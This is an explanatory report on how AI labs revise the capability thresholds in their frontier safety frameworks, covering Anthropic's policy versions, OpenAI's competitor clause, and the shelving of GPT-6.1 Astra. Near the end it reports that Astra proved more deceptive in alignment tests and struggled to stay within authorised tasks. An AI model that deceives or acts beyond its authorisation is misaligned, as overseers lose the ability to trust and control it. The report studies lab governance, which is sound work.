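For the August report, OpenAI set the dates the investigators could cover and excluded its own response to the attack. It allowed them to publish 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, although their private report had used more than 100. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits.

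They also acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this concern affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their findings, and their openness about the problem makes the report more credible. But the same concern could affect any observer who needs the company's goodwill to be invited back.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The comparison fits their daily access better than their powers. Bank examiners have legal authority to be there, as the Chemical Safety Board did when it investigated BP's Texas City refinery, while METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to it.

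Observers who stay inside a company could still narrow the gap between what it knows and what it discloses. California, for example, alleges that one company knew of 80 incidents and disclosed 27. Observers could also warn a lab that a limit is too loose before an agent reaches anyone, but the lab would still decide whether to tighten it. The warning would directly help an outsider like Hugging Face only if the lab acted on it or the observers published it in time, and OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication.

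## How AI labs revise their release thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each use a frontier safety framework to decide whether to release a model after testing it. The framework is a document that names levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards the company will need at each one. Each lab writes its own framework, judges whether a model has reached a level, and can rewrite the document even while a model is close to that level. In Utah, by contrast, the state must sign any change to a pilot program's limits.

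### What the thresholds control

If a model reaches a threshold, the company may release it to customers with filters that block certain requests, delay its release, or not release it at all. The company may also have to monitor the agents its own staff use.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and the others concern AI systems with enough access to commit serious sabotage and AI that automates research. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one, even if it doesn't plan to release it. The table compares the cyber and research thresholds, including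 Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | Cyber capability | AI doing AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No threshold | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI has doubled the pace of progress |
| OpenAI, High | The model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | The model helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would |
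| OpenAI, Critical | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | The model can fully automate AI research |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps enough with major attacks to add severe harm | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past, or can replace a research team at comparable cost |

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of its list of main threats. He understands the argument that they aren't catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks the company has to deal with them in practice. Anthropic describes its threshold policy as only one part of its approach to safety, so it may still have safeguards against cyberattacks without a threshold for them.

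At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision about whether the risks are acceptable. If their case depends largely on other companies' models being risky too, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, must also approve. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which leadership can accept or reject. Holding a model back costs the company sales, while the public would bear most of the harm from a dangerous release.

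### Anthropic's policy, version by version

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The table lists the main changes and the reasons for them from Anthropic's changelog, with a judgment of how each change affected the company's obligations.

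| Version | Change | Effect | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests after six months of improvements to a model, up from three | Weaker | The shorter interval led to rushed tests |
| 2.0 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically | Weaker | The ability, as first defined, didn't justify them |
| 2.0 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI development | Stronger | Progress could outpace the company's ability to assess risks |
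| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Stronger | To show which abilities need more than the existing safeguards |
| 2.1 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Weaker | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Weaker | Few employees could steal a model, and theft wasn't the main danger |
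| 3.0, February 2026 | Some safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry | Weaker | Pausing alone could leave the world less safe |
| 3.0 | Regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals | Stronger | To make the company more accountable |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The research threshold refers to the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity | Reworded | Readers could take the old wording either way |
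| 3.2, April 2026 | The trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stronger | None in the changelog |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons | Reworded | To match the threat more closely |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The research threshold doesn't apply if AI only offsets a slowdown | Narrower | The threshold is meant to catch runaway self-improvement |
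| 3.4 | Fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all with regular clearance | Weaker | Some information is too sensitive for a growing company |
| 3.4 | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Stronger | It already did so |

Version 3.0 made the largest change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The 2023 policy was similar, and a passage quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* describes it as implicitly requiring the company to pause training if its safety work fell behind.

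Since version 3.0, Anthropic's policy has separated what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, if AI automates research, Anthropic recommends that the industry have security strong enough to stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing a model. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development work, and test its models' behaviour more systematically. It says of the industry-wide recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

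Anthropic made several changes to its policy when a limit was about to apply or after it had missed one. Anthropic (2026) discloses in its list of revisions that, before version 2.0, it finished a set of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The lapse was small, and no model was known to be near the weapons threshold. Version 2.2 narrowed the security standard and took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic first applied that standard, to Claude Opus 4.

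On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross the research threshold then in force, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 replaced that threshold two weeks later. This announcement can't have caused the change, because a complete rewrite takes longer than two weeks to prepare, but Anthropic had written much the same about Opus 4.5, so it knew in the preceding months that its models were getting close to the threshold.

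### What counts as doubling

The research threshold shows how much can depend on wording. In version 3.4, Anthropic considers the pace of AI progress dramatically faster when it observes or expects:

r ≥ 2 × max(r₀, r₁)

Here r is the pace of progress, r₀ is the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and r₁ is the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. AI must also plausibly be responsible for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

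Anthropic gives an example in which the computing power used for training and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a year. Together they make a 9-fold gain. Twice that pace means two years' progress in one:

9 × 9 = 81

Version 3.0 had described this as compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. The two readings are far apart. If AI improves only the methods, and computing power still triples, the methods must improve 27-fold to reach 81. That is three years' worth of improvement in one year, because 27 = 3 × 3 × 3. Suppose that progress on methods depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, and that the computing power for experiments doesn't change. Then:

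√(speed-up of researchers' work) = 3

speed-up of researchers' work = 9

On these assumptions, researchers would have to work nine times as fast, not twice as fast, to meet the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a similar model and estimates that the necessary speed-up was 4 to 9 times at first and may now be about 10, because new improvements get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, so they would have passed a threshold of doubled productivity some time ago. The old text allowed both readings, and version 3.1, which Anthropic calls a clarification, adopts the one that makes the threshold much harder to meet.

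The July change narrowed the threshold again. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI keeps it at the old pace. The threshold doesn't apply, even though progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI. This fits the threshold's purpose, since a steady pace won't necessarily become a runaway one. A new risk model at JPMorgan had a similar effect when it brought a portfolio back under an unchanged limit.

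Version 3.4 took effect a week before 15 July, the key date in the dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models on that date were low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards the view that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is smaller than anyone could reliably measure, so the outcome depended on judgment.

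On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. According to a safety report dated the day before, its newest released model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic could have waited for clearer evidence, so the announcement counts against the idea that it redefined the threshold to avoid ever reaching it. But reaching the threshold now commits Anthropic to its own list of measures and doesn't automatically require a pause.

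Outsiders can't fully check the decision. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The redacted material included forecasts for future models.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. The second version is stricter in some ways and looser in others.

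| December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion is a tracked category | OpenAI deals with persuasion through other rules | Weaker |
| A model's autonomy is a tracked category | Self-improvement is tracked, but autonomous replication moves to a research category without High and Critical levels | Weaker |
| OpenAI may release a model if the risk after safeguards is medium or lower | It may release a High model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Reworded |
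| No exception for what rivals do | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Weaker, with conditions |

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes the research categories as areas where understanding is limited or the tests aren't good enough. That is a reason not to set precise thresholds for them, but it also means a model can become more autonomous in these areas without crossing a threshold.

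The last change in the table is the competitor clause. OpenAI attaches four conditions to it in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause exists because OpenAI's safeguards do less to protect the public if another company's unprotected model is already available.

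The framework lets OpenAI's leadership approve such revisions after the Safety Advisory Group has reviewed them. The clause came shortly before OpenAI first rated a model High. In February 2025 the company had written that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats, a capability it would rate High. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI warned again about biological weapons in June and released ChatGPT Agent, rated High, in July. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked the clause to pressure on AI companies to release models quickly, and noted that critics had already accused OpenAI of lowering its standards.

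Anthropic also made some of its commitments depend on its rivals' progress and precautions. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay development or release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with similarly advanced models are taking strong precautions, it will delay until its own are at least as good. If one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly adopt, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

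OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies differ in what happens when the company lacks evidence about its rivals. OpenAI's requirements stay in force, because it can loosen them only with evidence that a rival is careless. Anthropic's promise to delay doesn't apply without evidence about its rivals, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. Critics called OpenAI's clause too permissive, but on this point it is stricter than Anthropic's later policy.

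### Badly drawn thresholds or drift

The companies argue that their early thresholds were partly guesses, because nobody in 2023 knew which abilities would be dangerous, how to test for them or which safeguards would work. Anthropic found that fixed lists of controls were too rigid and that its prescribed tests went out of date. Labs that keep using a bad test because they once promised to can waste effort and miss a real danger.

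In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and improve the rest. Its argument about competition is separate, since even a well-drawn threshold can be too damaging for one company to keep alone. Anthropic reasons that if a careful company stops and a careless one doesn't, the careless one sets the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. It also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it weakened the promise in anticipation of a problem.

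Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and advocated the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He says one original goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards by linking those safeguards to what the companies could train.

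The new safety goals may still do some of this, though missing one wouldn't stop a release. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards on 6 October 2026, almost three months before its deadline.

Critics reply that people relied on the earlier promises. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, a reader recalls Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment and telling him to hold the company to it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous, and asks how much the company had benefited from people's trust in that commitment. Someone who joined Anthropic because of the promise can't easily undo that decision.

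Anthropic's board approved these revisions, and the company published them with reasons, much as a refinery would under management of change. They therefore aren't strictly set-point drift, which happens without a new decision, but a series of deliberate decisions can have the same effect. Since May 2025, Anthropic has mostly strengthened its reporting requirements and weakened the requirements it must meet before going ahead. The timing fits the critics' account, but it also has an innocent explanation, because people notice an ambiguity in a threshold when they have to apply it. A change made well before any model was close to the threshold would be easier to trust.

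*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't follow. It describes the new reports as valuable, though they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and raises the concern that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The conclusion is reasonable if Anthropic would have broken the promise it dropped, but nobody knows whether it would have.

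### GPT-6.1 Astra and the "Critical" rating

OpenAI's models quickly approached its cyber thresholds. One model scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises in August 2025, and another scored 76% in November. In December, Axios reported that the company was planning as though each new model could reach the High capability level. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a coming model, Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reports that earlier OpenAI models had been rated High.

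Eleven days later, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. The revision came after a model had neared the threshold, but some revision was unavoidable because the 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development at Critical until it had specified suitable safeguards, which it hadn't yet done. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause shows that safety concerns could interrupt valuable work at the company, although the attack on Hugging Face had given it another reason to stop.

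In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. This is the clearest case of a lab keeping to its standard, since OpenAI gave up a planned release when competition was intense. The standard is also the one that most directly concerns an agent's operating envelope.

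OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The tracked categories in the 2025 framework measure what a model can do, not whether it stays within its task, so OpenAI apparently applied a separate standard when it shelved GPT-6.1. Outsiders would need the pass mark and both models' results to tell whether GPT-6.2 met the same standard or an easier one. OpenAI wrote that month that stricter requirements were slowing its releases, which suggests that it didn't simply lower the standard, but this is the company's own account.

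OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cyber capability. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 1 December that its tests supported the rating. Both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, though nobody was defending the network and a set-up error gave them extra access at the start. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do. The 2025 framework allows the release of a Critical model but requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, and OpenAI decides whether they do.

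On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Version 3.1 of the company's policy had made explicit that it may pause even when the policy doesn't require it. While it lasts, a voluntary pause can protect the public as much as a required one, but Anthropic can decide to end it.

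### Outside limits on revision

AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor could check whether a company followed its framework, but would have less basis for objecting if the company had just loosened that framework, unless the January standards set a minimum.

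California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. A company that breaks the law or misleads the public about following its framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require the justification to be good, and a company can publish it after the change has taken effect. Several of Anthropic's revisions became relevant less than 30 days after they were made.

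The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks for a changelog that explains how and why a framework has changed. Signatories must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, but they need only publish a summary, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian and European requirements. It includes a section on how the company updates and approves the framework. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents, so the public may have to compare two sets of promises from the same company.

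Securities law had a more immediate effect. In a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its research threshold. Misleading statements in such a filing can lead to lawsuits. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. An earlier version of the filing also warned that Anthropic might rewrite the policy, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026). Investors therefore learned from a legally required document that Anthropic had met the threshold, while the safety policy let the company choose when to announce it.

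None of these rules stops a company from lowering a threshold. Anthropic's chief executive proposes a law that would go further by requiring risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Anthropic plans to have its own policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Version 3.4 already acknowledges that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which companies must make a case for their models' safety, and whether that case is good enough.
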